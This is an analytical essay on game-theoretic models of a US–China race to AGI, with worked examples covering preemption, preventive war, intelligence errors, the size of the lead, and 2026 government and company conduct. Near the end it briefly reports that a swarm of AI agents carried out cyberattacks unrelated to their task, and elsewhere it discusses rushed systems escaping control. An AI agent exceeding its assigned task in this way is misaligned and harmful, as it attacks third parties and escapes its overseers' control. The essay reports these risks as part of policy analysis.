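In these models, each state chooses once how careful to be. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) instead studies the choice of when to move. Two firms work on rival inventions, which improve by random amounts at random times, and each firm sees only its own progress. Either firm can end the race at any moment by patenting what it has. The equivalent for a state would be to deploy its current system rather than wait for a better one.

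Each firm patents once its invention is good enough, and its standard falls over time. At first the rival has probably achieved little, so waiting is fairly safe. Waiting becomes riskier the longer the rival goes without patenting, because the rival has had more time to make progress and one more breakthrough may be enough to make it patent.

Suppose that each project averages one breakthrough a year, that breakthroughs vary in size but add 1 to a project's value on average, and that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. Research costs nothing extra, and the firm that comes second gets nothing. By the paper's formulas, a firm with a secret rival at first waits until its project is worth nearly 10, about the same as if it had no rival, but this threshold falls towards 0.9 as time passes. If the firms can see each other's progress, they stop by the time their two projects together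 are worth 1.8, because each wants to move just before the other and can see when the other will be ready.

Secrecy delays the first move in this model, which supports Tan's worry that monitoring becomes dangerous when both sides are close to deployment. But the model leaves out the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states, and the delay would make AGI safer only if they used it for testing.

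A rival's failure to deploy can also be evidence that the technology is unsafe. In *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021), two players receive separate evidence about the same risky project, and each wants to be first. A player who could go first has to consider why the other has not. Suppose Norland thinks an AGI design is 80 percent likely to be safe. Westmark's tests flag a problem in 60 percent of unsafe designs and 10 percent of safe ones, and Westmark would have deployed if its tests had come back clean. Seeing that Westmark has not deployed should lower Norland's estimate to 40 percent. If there is an even chance that Westmark has no working system yet, the estimate falls only to 73 percent. The paper finds that players wait longer when their evidence is private, because they want more of it to offset the bad news that a rival's inaction may reflect.

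A state may not even know it has a rival. In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) model a race that competitors enter secretly and at random times. They find that private information tends to reduce the waste caused by rushing.

### Attacking a project that may not exist

Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the large, rapid shifts in power that can provoke a preventive attack mostly come from military programmes that a government chooses to start. If everyone could see that choice, the threat of attack would deter it and there would be no war. But if the programme can be hidden, a government may hope to finish it before anyone notices, and a rival may attack to prevent that, even without proof that the programme exists.

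Westmark would build in secret if Norland never attacked without evidence, but Norland would always attack if Westmark always built. In equilibrium, both therefore act at random, with probabilities that Debs and Monteiro derive. Suppose a successful programme would shift 0.5 from Norland to Westmark, Norland would lose 0.2 by attacking, and Westmark would spend 0.1 on the programme. The table applies their formulas to these illustrative numbers.

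| Chance of detecting a secret programme | Westmark builds | Norland attacks if it has no evidence | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 60% | 71% | 36% |
| 70% | 69% | 33% | 66% | 16% |
| Above 80% | Never | Never | 0% | None |

Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars rarer, but the improvement is slow until detection is good enough to deter Westmark completely. Below that point, better detection makes Westmark more likely to build, because Norland relies more on evidence and less on suspicion, which gives an undetected programme a better chance of surviving.

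According to a reply to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, weapons inspections can also prevent war by making a secret programme more expensive. In the example, if Norland detects half of all programmes, war no longer occurs once the programme costs Westmark more than 0.25. This may work less well for AI, because a government may profit from AI research even if it never gains a military advantage, so the programme could have no net cost. Inspectors would have to make only the dangerous work unprofitable.

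The table assumes that a state either has a programme or does not. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a programme that advances by chance over time, while an observer gets imperfect information about its progress. Without a deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Suppose Westmark's project needs two more breakthroughs and can make at most one a year. Norland loses nothing by waiting this year, and the project may stall, but once only one breakthrough is left, waiting another year could be too long. If Norland underestimates Westmark's progress by one breakthrough, Westmark could succeed before Norland attacks, and if Norland overestimates it by one, Norland will fight a war that it could have postponed or avoided.

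In Bas and Coe's model, war does not occur once the rising state has nuclear weapons, because the observer would rather make an offer that the rising state will accept. War is therefore most likely just before the programme succeeds. They report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the historical encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker.

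Their model also suggests that improving monitoring or delaying programmes can encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that sabotage and missile defence may also backfire, since a measure that discourages one state can encourage another.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose Norland thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Westmark is near AGI, and Norland's intelligence agency is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not Westmark is near. If the agency raises an alarm, the chance that Westmark is near AGI rises to only 31 percent. In 100 such situations, Westmark would be near in 10, and the agency would detect 8 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 18 of the other 90, so only 8 of the 26 alarms would be correct. If the agency instead reported nothing unusual, the chance would fall below 3 percent.

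With the same losses as in the first section (here 100 if Westmark completes AGI and 60 from attacking now), Norland should attack only if Westmark is more than 60 percent likely to be near AGI. After one alarm the chance is 31 percent, which is too low. A second alarm from an independent source raises it to 64 percent, which is high enough, although Westmark would still not be near AGI in more than a third of such cases. If the second agency has only repeated the first one's source, the chance is still 31 percent, and Norland attacks by mistake because it has counted the same evidence twice.

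The quality of intelligence hardly matters when attacking does the attacker little harm. If an attack lowered Norland's payoff by only 5, the original 10 percent suspicion would be enough for it to attack, and it would hold back only if an intelligence report found nothing.

It takes much less suspicion to start a race than to justify an attack. With the RAND payoffs at K = 2, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival is doing the same. Suppose Norland is 90 percent sure that Westmark is holding back, and the agency now reports on whether Westmark has secretly started to accelerate. An alarm lowers Norland's confidence to 69 percent, so it accelerates. If both states are in fact holding back and each receives one report of this quality, there is a 36 percent chance that a false alarm sets off a race. At K = 16, neither state would react to such an alarm,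 because each would need to be only 10 percent sure that the other was holding back.

Earlier reports help. If an independent report found nothing last year, this year's alarm lowers Norland's confidence only back to 90 percent. But this assumes Westmark could not have started since that report, and when the technology is moving fast, Norland wants to know whether it has.

### How good has intelligence been?

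Real agencies may be better at recognizing when a rival is near AGI than when it is not, or the reverse, so assuming they are right 80 percent of the time in both cases is a simplification. The next table again uses a 10 percent prior chance that the rival is near AGI.

| Type of agency | Projects it detects | False alarms when there is no project | Chance the rival is near after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
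|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Quick to warn | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Slow to warn | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

The history of nuclear intelligence includes both kinds of error. Fear of a German bomb did much to drive the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the project if he had known the Germans would fail. American intelligence eventually assessed the German programme correctly. The historian Vince Houghton, as summarised by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, credits this to one man, General Leslie Groves, having control of the whole effort. But better information did not make the project more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

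The same government then underestimated the Soviet Union. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never happen. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

During the missile gap scare of the late 1950s, by contrast, the United States overestimated Soviet progress. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Khrushchev had wanted to persuade the Americans that they could not catch up, but his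 bluff made them hurry. A rival can therefore cause false alarms on purpose, which the calculation above leaves out.

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their model with the 2003 Iraq war, which the United States started in the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees this mistake as part of a decades-long pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. A researcher who compared American, British and German intelligence for Good Authority describes a more mixed record of needless panics and surprises. North Korea may be one of the surprises, since President Trump was reportedly told that he would have at least four years to stop it from developing a missile that could hit an American city.

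Intelligence agencies' record of predicting nuclear proliferation may also have improved. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* scores testable assessments country by country and investigates why they became more accurate over time. But agencies had decades to learn about nuclear programmes, which need known amounts of uranium or plutonium and usually end in a test that others can detect. They have no such experience with AGI, and no completed AGI project to check their methods against.

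### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Large, physical things are the easiest to observe. Satellites can photograph data centres, power lines and cooling equipment, and trade records give some idea of how many advanced chips a country has bought. Anyone can test a model that a company has released. A good intelligence service can learn more, and Delaney expects China to be able to track technical work inside American projects.

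Algorithms and unreleased models are much harder to observe than chips. A released model shows only the minimum its developer can do, and a photograph of a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are training a new system, serving customers or testing for safety. Suppose Norland can count Westmark's chips to within 10 percent, but knows only that Westmark's algorithms are between half and twice as efficient as its own. If Norland counts as many chips in Westmark as it has itself, Westmark's effective computing power could be anywhere from 45 to 220 percent of Norland's. Even a perfect chip count would only narrow that range to between 50 and 200 percent.

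Delaney thinks a new algorithm is unlikely to produce an unexpected jump, because progress has been steady, but he accepts that such a jump could surprise China. He also thinks many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with good spies might therefore know what AI its rival has built and still misjudge what that AI can do. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders can read the same uncertain evidence differently, even within one government.

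The information outsiders can see may also be the most dangerous to share. If AGI comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, the race is decisive and outsiders can tell from chip counts who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness between close rivals increases the risk in such a race. If AGI instead depends on ideas nobody has had yet, the race is less decisive and openness would help, but rivals have little to observe.

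This warning applies to information about capability. Sytsma and Moon's model depends on evidence that a state is keeping to an agreed limit, and an inspector can confirm this without revealing how capable the state's best AI system is.

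## What justifies the values given to the prize, the danger and the lead?

Good spies can tell a government how far its rival has got, but not how much it would gain by coming first or how likely a rushed system is to escape control. Anyone who applies a race model has to estimate these two values as well, and small changes in them can determine whether the model predicts a race that nobody can stop or one that a little trust would prevent.

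### Does the winner take everything?

If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, second place is worth very little, which is why Tan sets B at roughly zero. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains how a state might gain that advantage, then disputes the argument. On this argument, AGI would automate most labour, large numbers of AGI systems would speed up research, and the resulting economic and technological lead would produce a military one. AI systems that design their successors could widen the gap very quickly. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

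Fearon doubts that the winner's wealth would let it dominate a loser that has nuclear weapons. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against an American invasion. To change this, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. The rival could respond by cutting its launch systems off from outside networks, adding decoys, hiding missile submarines in a large lake or smuggling bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

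Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so even an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance that one would succeed. For example, if a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 percent of the time, it would succeed only about 37 percent of the time.

This is a good argument that a nuclear-armed loser would keep its independence, but it doesn't show that losing would be harmless. Fearon accepts, for example, that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome will run the greater risk of nuclear war. A state that lost the race could therefore defend its vital interests while losing on lesser ones.

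Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if AGI can have any power we imagine, no policy can protect against it. Racing to get such powers would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

The gorilla comparison is a reason to give a decisive advantage some probability, though not necessarily a high one. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, even a modest probability can cause a race. Suppose first place is worth 10 and x = 0.3. If the winner gains a decisive advantage, second place is worth −10 and speeding up is worth 4. If it does not, second place is worth 8 and speeding up is worth 0.4. When K is 1, a state will race whatever its rival does once it thinks a decisive advantage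 is more than 17 percent likely. When K is 2, the threshold is 44 percent. So a government could race even if it thinks Fearon is probably right.

### Can the loser copy the winner?

A state with very advanced AI might dominate one that has only today's AI, but not one whose AI is slightly less advanced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability, where a state might need to reach level 30 while its rival is still at level 15. They doubt that a leader could get that far ahead, partly because its rivals could sabotage its project or steal from it. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level is enough to stop the best-resourced governments. A rival could therefore steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training.

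A lagging state can close part of the gap without breaking into the leader's systems by using distillation, training one model on the answers of another. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But a country that copies a model still needs chips to run it, and the leader can improve its security.

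Copying reduces the gain from speeding up, (0.5 − x)(A − B). B rises if the loser can copy the winner's AGI, and x moves closer to 0.5 if the slower side can copy during the race. The table shows the gain for A = 10.

| Payoff to the second (B) | Gain from speeding up, x = 0.3 | Gain from speeding up, x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

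When K is 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma wherever the gain is above 1. At x = 0.3, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once B reaches 5. If B is 8, a state should hold back when it is more than 40 percent sure that its rival will too. At x = 0.4, the dilemma disappears as soon as B reaches zero, so easy copying during the race can remove it even if the loser gets nothing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with a table in which mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. If racing alone were worth 2, a state should hold back when it is more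 than 50 percent sure that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, an effect the table leaves out.

### Where does a 15 percent danger come from?

For their 15 percent chance that a state which wins by racing loses control of superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues cite two surveys.

Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the larger one in 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was between 14 and 19 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. Roussel and colleagues quote the finding that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave an outcome this bad at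 least a 10 percent chance.

In the older survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers to suppose that machines had reached human-level intelligence and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, the respondents gave a combined 31 percent to the two worst, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". The "on balance bad" category includes outcomes far milder than a catastrophe.

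The model depends on how much danger racing adds, but neither survey asked about that. Respondents estimated the overall risk from AI, taking into account whatever they expected governments to do about it. If they expected some restraint, their answers are too low for an all-out race. But if a careful project is also dangerous, racing adds less than the total risk. Suppose a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful winner has a 10 percent chance. Racing then adds only 5 percentage points, but Roussel and colleagues would count all 15 because they assume that a state that pauses is perfectly safe.

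There is even less evidence for how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing expert letters, new safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity. This evidence shows that concern is widespread, but not how large the harm would be, since people might worry about a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good or one two hundred times as bad.

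### Is a doubtful number better than none?

One objection to a figure like 15 percent is that it makes a guess look like a measurement. Fearon points out that military forecasts often concern events for which there can be no real test data, so it is hard to tell whether a forecast is an improvement or highly misleading. Forecasts of losing control of a superintelligence have the same problem. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the experts say 1 percent and half say 29 percent, the average is 15 percent, which none of them believes.

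The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and every decision implies some estimate. With the RAND payoffs of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, speeding up is worth 1.6. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, a government that races regardless of what its rival does is acting as if racing adds less than 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the loss would be only 10, the limit is 16 percentage points.

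Working backwards avoids much of the false precision. In the first case, a government only has to decide whether racing adds more than 1.6 points, and estimates of 5, 15 and 30 percent all lead to the same choice. In the second, the choice depends on whether the true figure is 15 or 17 percent, which no survey can settle.

### How large is the lead?

Most estimates of the American lead over China compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, commentators often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. For instance, the newsletter Interconnects wrote in July 2026 that "either" the open-to-closed or the American-to-Chinese gap had shrunk from a debated 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

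In December 2026, the engineer Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap between closed and open-weight models by finding when a closed public model first matched the best open-weight one. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese-language summary of his work, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on December 3. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so the estimate depends partly on when it is made.

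Chinese models are further behind in some fields. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, against an overall average of four months between January and May. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In May, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

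Other reports give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found an American lead of 2.7 percent in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on the index's scale. On the index in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, which is 28 percent lower. On the index that Raschka used, the same models score 368 and 337, a difference of 8 percent. A gap in months is easier to interpret because it at least shows how long the leader's advantage has lasted.

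Comparing public models can make the American lead look smaller than it is. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. American companies may also have stronger unreleased systems. And a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model. Kimi K3 is free to download, but Mozilla's recommended setup for it needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

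Comparing China's open-weight models with closed American ones could also exaggerate the American lead, if China's best system is one that its developer has not released. Theft could end the lead suddenly, and a better model does not help an army that is slow to adopt it.

Leads may not last until AGI arrives. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the top model for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has stayed on top for much more than three months. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter controls on chips and distillation might widen the Chinese lag to nine months. If AI made research five times as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as fifteen months do today.

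A model that uses any of these figures also needs an assumption about how much luck matters. The next table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to a lead measured in months, with K = 2, B = 0 and their usual assumption about how much racing improves a state's odds. The "scale of luck" is the lead that would give the leader a 73 percent chance of winning when both sides move at the same pace.

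| Lead | Scale of luck | Leader's chance at equal pace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 73% | Both race |
| 6 months | 3 months | 88% | Only the laggard races |
| 3 months | 12 months | 56% | Trust game |
| 6 months | 12 months | 62% | Both race |

The gap between Raschka's estimate and Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure is large enough to change the outcome in this example. The value chosen for the scale of luck can also change the outcome, and there is no comparable evidence for that value.

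### What matters is what leaders believe

Governments base their choices on what they believe about the prize, the danger and the lead, but the consequences depend on the true values. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do.

One side's mistake about the prize can be enough to start a race, just as a low estimate of K can. Suppose that A = 10, x = 0.3 and K = 1, and that second place is worth 8, but Norland believes it is worth −10. Norland races. Westmark knows the true value and would have preferred that both sides hold back, which would have given each of them 9. But once Norland races, Westmark gets 8 by racing and only 7.6 by holding back, so both race and get 8.

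Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a similar problem with the lead. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks, yet many Americans fear that China is about to win because it has more electricity, more engineers or more data. Qian replies that extra electricity cannot make up for missing chips, and that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If Qian is right about the source of the fear, a larger measured lead might not make Washington more willing to slow down.

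### Changing the numbers

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs within a plausible range to see whether its conclusion changes. Roussel and colleagues do this by mapping the outcomes for different leads and values of K, then repeating the exercise with a smaller prize and with greater uncertainty. However, they keep the danger at 15 percent throughout. Growiec and Prettner also vary how patient their planner is. Abraham and colleagues express their main results as inequalities, so readers can try their own values.

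In the model of Roussel and colleagues, cutting corners on safety also makes a racer faster, so assuming a greater danger also means assuming a bigger boost to speed from cutting corners. Their formulas can be used to run the missing test. The table shows the results with and without this link, for level states with B = 0 and σ = 0.1.

| Danger if the winner raced | Boost grows with the danger: trust game | Boost stays the same: trust game |
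|---|---|---|
| 5% | K from 2.9 to 5.2 | K from 6.8 to 32.1 |
| 15% | K from 1.6 to 8.9 | K from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| 30% | K from 0.6 to 21.3 | K from 0.3 to 3.1 |

Below each range both states race, and above it both pause even without trusting each other. At K = 10 and a danger of 15 percent, both pause even without trust. If the danger rises to 30 percent and the boost (the speed a state gains by neglecting safety) grows with it, the pause depends on trust, because a state that holds back alone is much more likely to lose. If the boost stays the same, both still pause without trust. The effect of a greater danger therefore depends on the size of the boost, which the surveys did not cover.

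## Do governments and firms behave as the models predict?

Nobody can measure the prize or the danger directly, but the models can be compared with what governments and AI companies have done. In the models, a racer puts in more effort because its rival does and accepts more danger to go faster, so working hard on AI is not enough to count as racing. A real racer should also sometimes name the rival as its reason. Each of these signs is weak alone because each can have another cause. A company may build data centres because customers will pay for them, a government may dislike regulation in every industry, and an official may talk about China mainly to get a bigger budget.

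### Measuring how rivals react

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker, began modelling arms races before the Second World War. He used a pair of equations, one for each country:

yearly change in own spending = (reaction × rival's spending) − (fatigue × own spending) + grievance.

Reaction is how strongly a country responds to its rival's weapons. Fatigue is how strongly the burden of its own weapons holds back its spending, and grievance covers every motive for arming that would remain if the rival disarmed. If both countries have a reaction of 0.2, a fatigue of 0.3 and a grievance of 10, each country's spending settles at 100. If neither reacted to the other, it would settle at 33, so the rivalry accounts for the other 67. If reaction rises to 0.4, it exceeds fatigue and spending never settles.

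Statisticians estimate how strongly states react to a rival's military spending by fitting arms-race equations to years of budget figures. For the United States and the Soviet Union, the estimates were often weak or unstable, partly because each country's military budget also depended on its own previous budgets.

Growth in two countries' spending does not by itself show that they are reacting to each other. Suppose better chips make AI more profitable, and Norland and Westmark both raise their spending by 30 percent a year for that reason alone. If Norland starts at 100 and Westmark at 50, Norland's first increase is 30, or 60 percent of Westmark's spending, and the proportion stays the same every year. An analyst who left out the chips would mistake this for a strong reaction of 0.6 by Norland to Westmark's spending.

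Unexpected changes in spending give better evidence of whether states react to each other. If one state unexpectedly doubles its AI spending and its rival then exceeds its own earlier plans, while countries that aren't rivals keep to theirs, the rival has probably reacted. This test can still miss a reaction, because a government may respond to what it expects its rival to do next year. AI budgets are also hard to interpret, because companies do most of the spending and the same data centre can train a new model or answer shoppers' questions.

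### The American record

The US government openly describes its AI policy as a race. The title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan begins *Winning the Race*, and the plan proposes to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and sell American AI to allies. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission that November compares the project's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

The details of U.S. policy fit a race to AGI less well than its language does. The Genesis Mission is mostly a plan for using AI, in which the Department of Energy will apply its supercomputers and scientific data to AI-assisted research in fields such as fusion. The Action Plan also supports research on controlling AI and tests of frontier models for national security risks. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*,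 note that the American and Chinese action plans both call for open models. A government would be unlikely to want its companies to give their models away if it expected the loser of the race to get nothing.

Limits on chip exports are the clearest American policy directed at China, and they slow it down without making American projects any less careful. But the government has also licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That reasoning makes sense in a long commercial contest, but much less in a race for a prize that only one country can win.

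President Trump has described that kind of prize. In September 2026 he said there would be a winner and a loser and "probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. In the common notation, he put B near zero. He also seems to think the danger is low. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that critics were raising "things that won't happen". He added that winning would help deal with the risks, which resembles the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium.

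If Trump means what he says, his refusal to slow down depends more on this low estimate of the danger than on fear of China. After meeting President Xi Jinping that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, perhaps two (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Most estimates of the lead are much shorter than a year. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, however, a state that is a year ahead has a 98 percent chance of winning at equal pace, if the scale of luck is three months. With K = 2, B = 0 and their usual boost from racing, such a state gains by racing against a rival that also races only if it thinks the danger of losing control from racing is below about 2 percent. If the rival pauses, the limit is about half a percent. A leader who believed that the lead was a year and the danger was serious would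 therefore slow down regardless of what China did.

The evidence that Washington has traded safety for speed is mixed. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The administration has opposed stricter rules, but this is weak evidence of a reaction to China because it also favours deregulation in industries that have no Chinese rival.

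### The Chinese record

China's official plans are ambitious, but they emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI first. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The main targets of the August 2025 "AI Plus" policy are for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

Private investment in AI has also been far lower in China than in the United States, at about $9 billion against $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These figures leave out much of the money that Chinese governments provide. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Daniels and Dohmen think the rivalry is increasingly about influence over the AI that the rest of the world uses, and releasing open models is a good way to gain it.

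In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to the news site AsiaOne. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The proposal suggests that Beijing considers some of its AI worth keeping from others, and it may be a response to the American controls, but it does not make Chinese AI advance faster.

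None of this shows what China would do if it had more chips. A country that cannot buy the best hardware may concentrate on adoption because it has little choice. Following closely is also a sensible strategy for a country that is behind and can copy what works.

The models cannot easily explain why a leader would race when the laggard does not. This is not one of the four outcomes in Roussel and colleagues' model, and in the RAND model a country whose rival accelerates always does better by accelerating too. China may doubt that the prize exists or that extra effort would improve its odds. American leaders may also be racing against a Chinese project that is mostly imagined.

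### Is the race mostly talk?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge finds little evidence that China is rushing to build superintelligence, and worries that American talk of a race could help to start one. He and three colleagues have also written about technology companies' role as power brokers in the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would help Meta whether or not China was racing.

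Talk can start a race in a coordination game. With the RAND payoffs at K = 2, a state holds back only if it is at least 80 percent confident that its rival will too. Speeches that lowered Washington's confidence in China's restraint from 85 to 75 percent would therefore make it race, and China would then have a reason to race too.

Even if China is not secretly trying to build AGI, there is a case that the race is real, because China is reacting to its rivals. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes two governments that each interpret the other's moves as hostile. Xi has accused the United States and its allies of "containment, suppression, and encirclement", and China's leaders have responded by trying to build up their own technology and armed forces. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who says the Chinese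 military wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries.

Leaders on both sides also treat proposals for restraint as a trick. When the head of Anthropic proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Trump called the campaign a conspiracy that helped China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump's complaint could be right if only America slowed, because China would catch up, and the Chinese complaint could be right if both slowed, because America would keep its lead.

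The two governments have nevertheless begun to cooperate. At their September summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement included this. Bessent also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

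These agreements are poor evidence against a race, because none of them limits how fast either country develops AI, and two states racing as fast as they can would still want a hotline. RAND's paper had already found that the two countries had reason to cooperate against AI agents acting on their own and against amateurs building weapons of mass destruction, even while they competed for military power.

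### What the companies did in autumn 2026

AI companies give a clearer picture than governments, because their leaders spent the autumn openly debating whether to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress should be slower, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinate within democratic countries, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

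| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus mentions a training delay of more than a month |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
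| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks |

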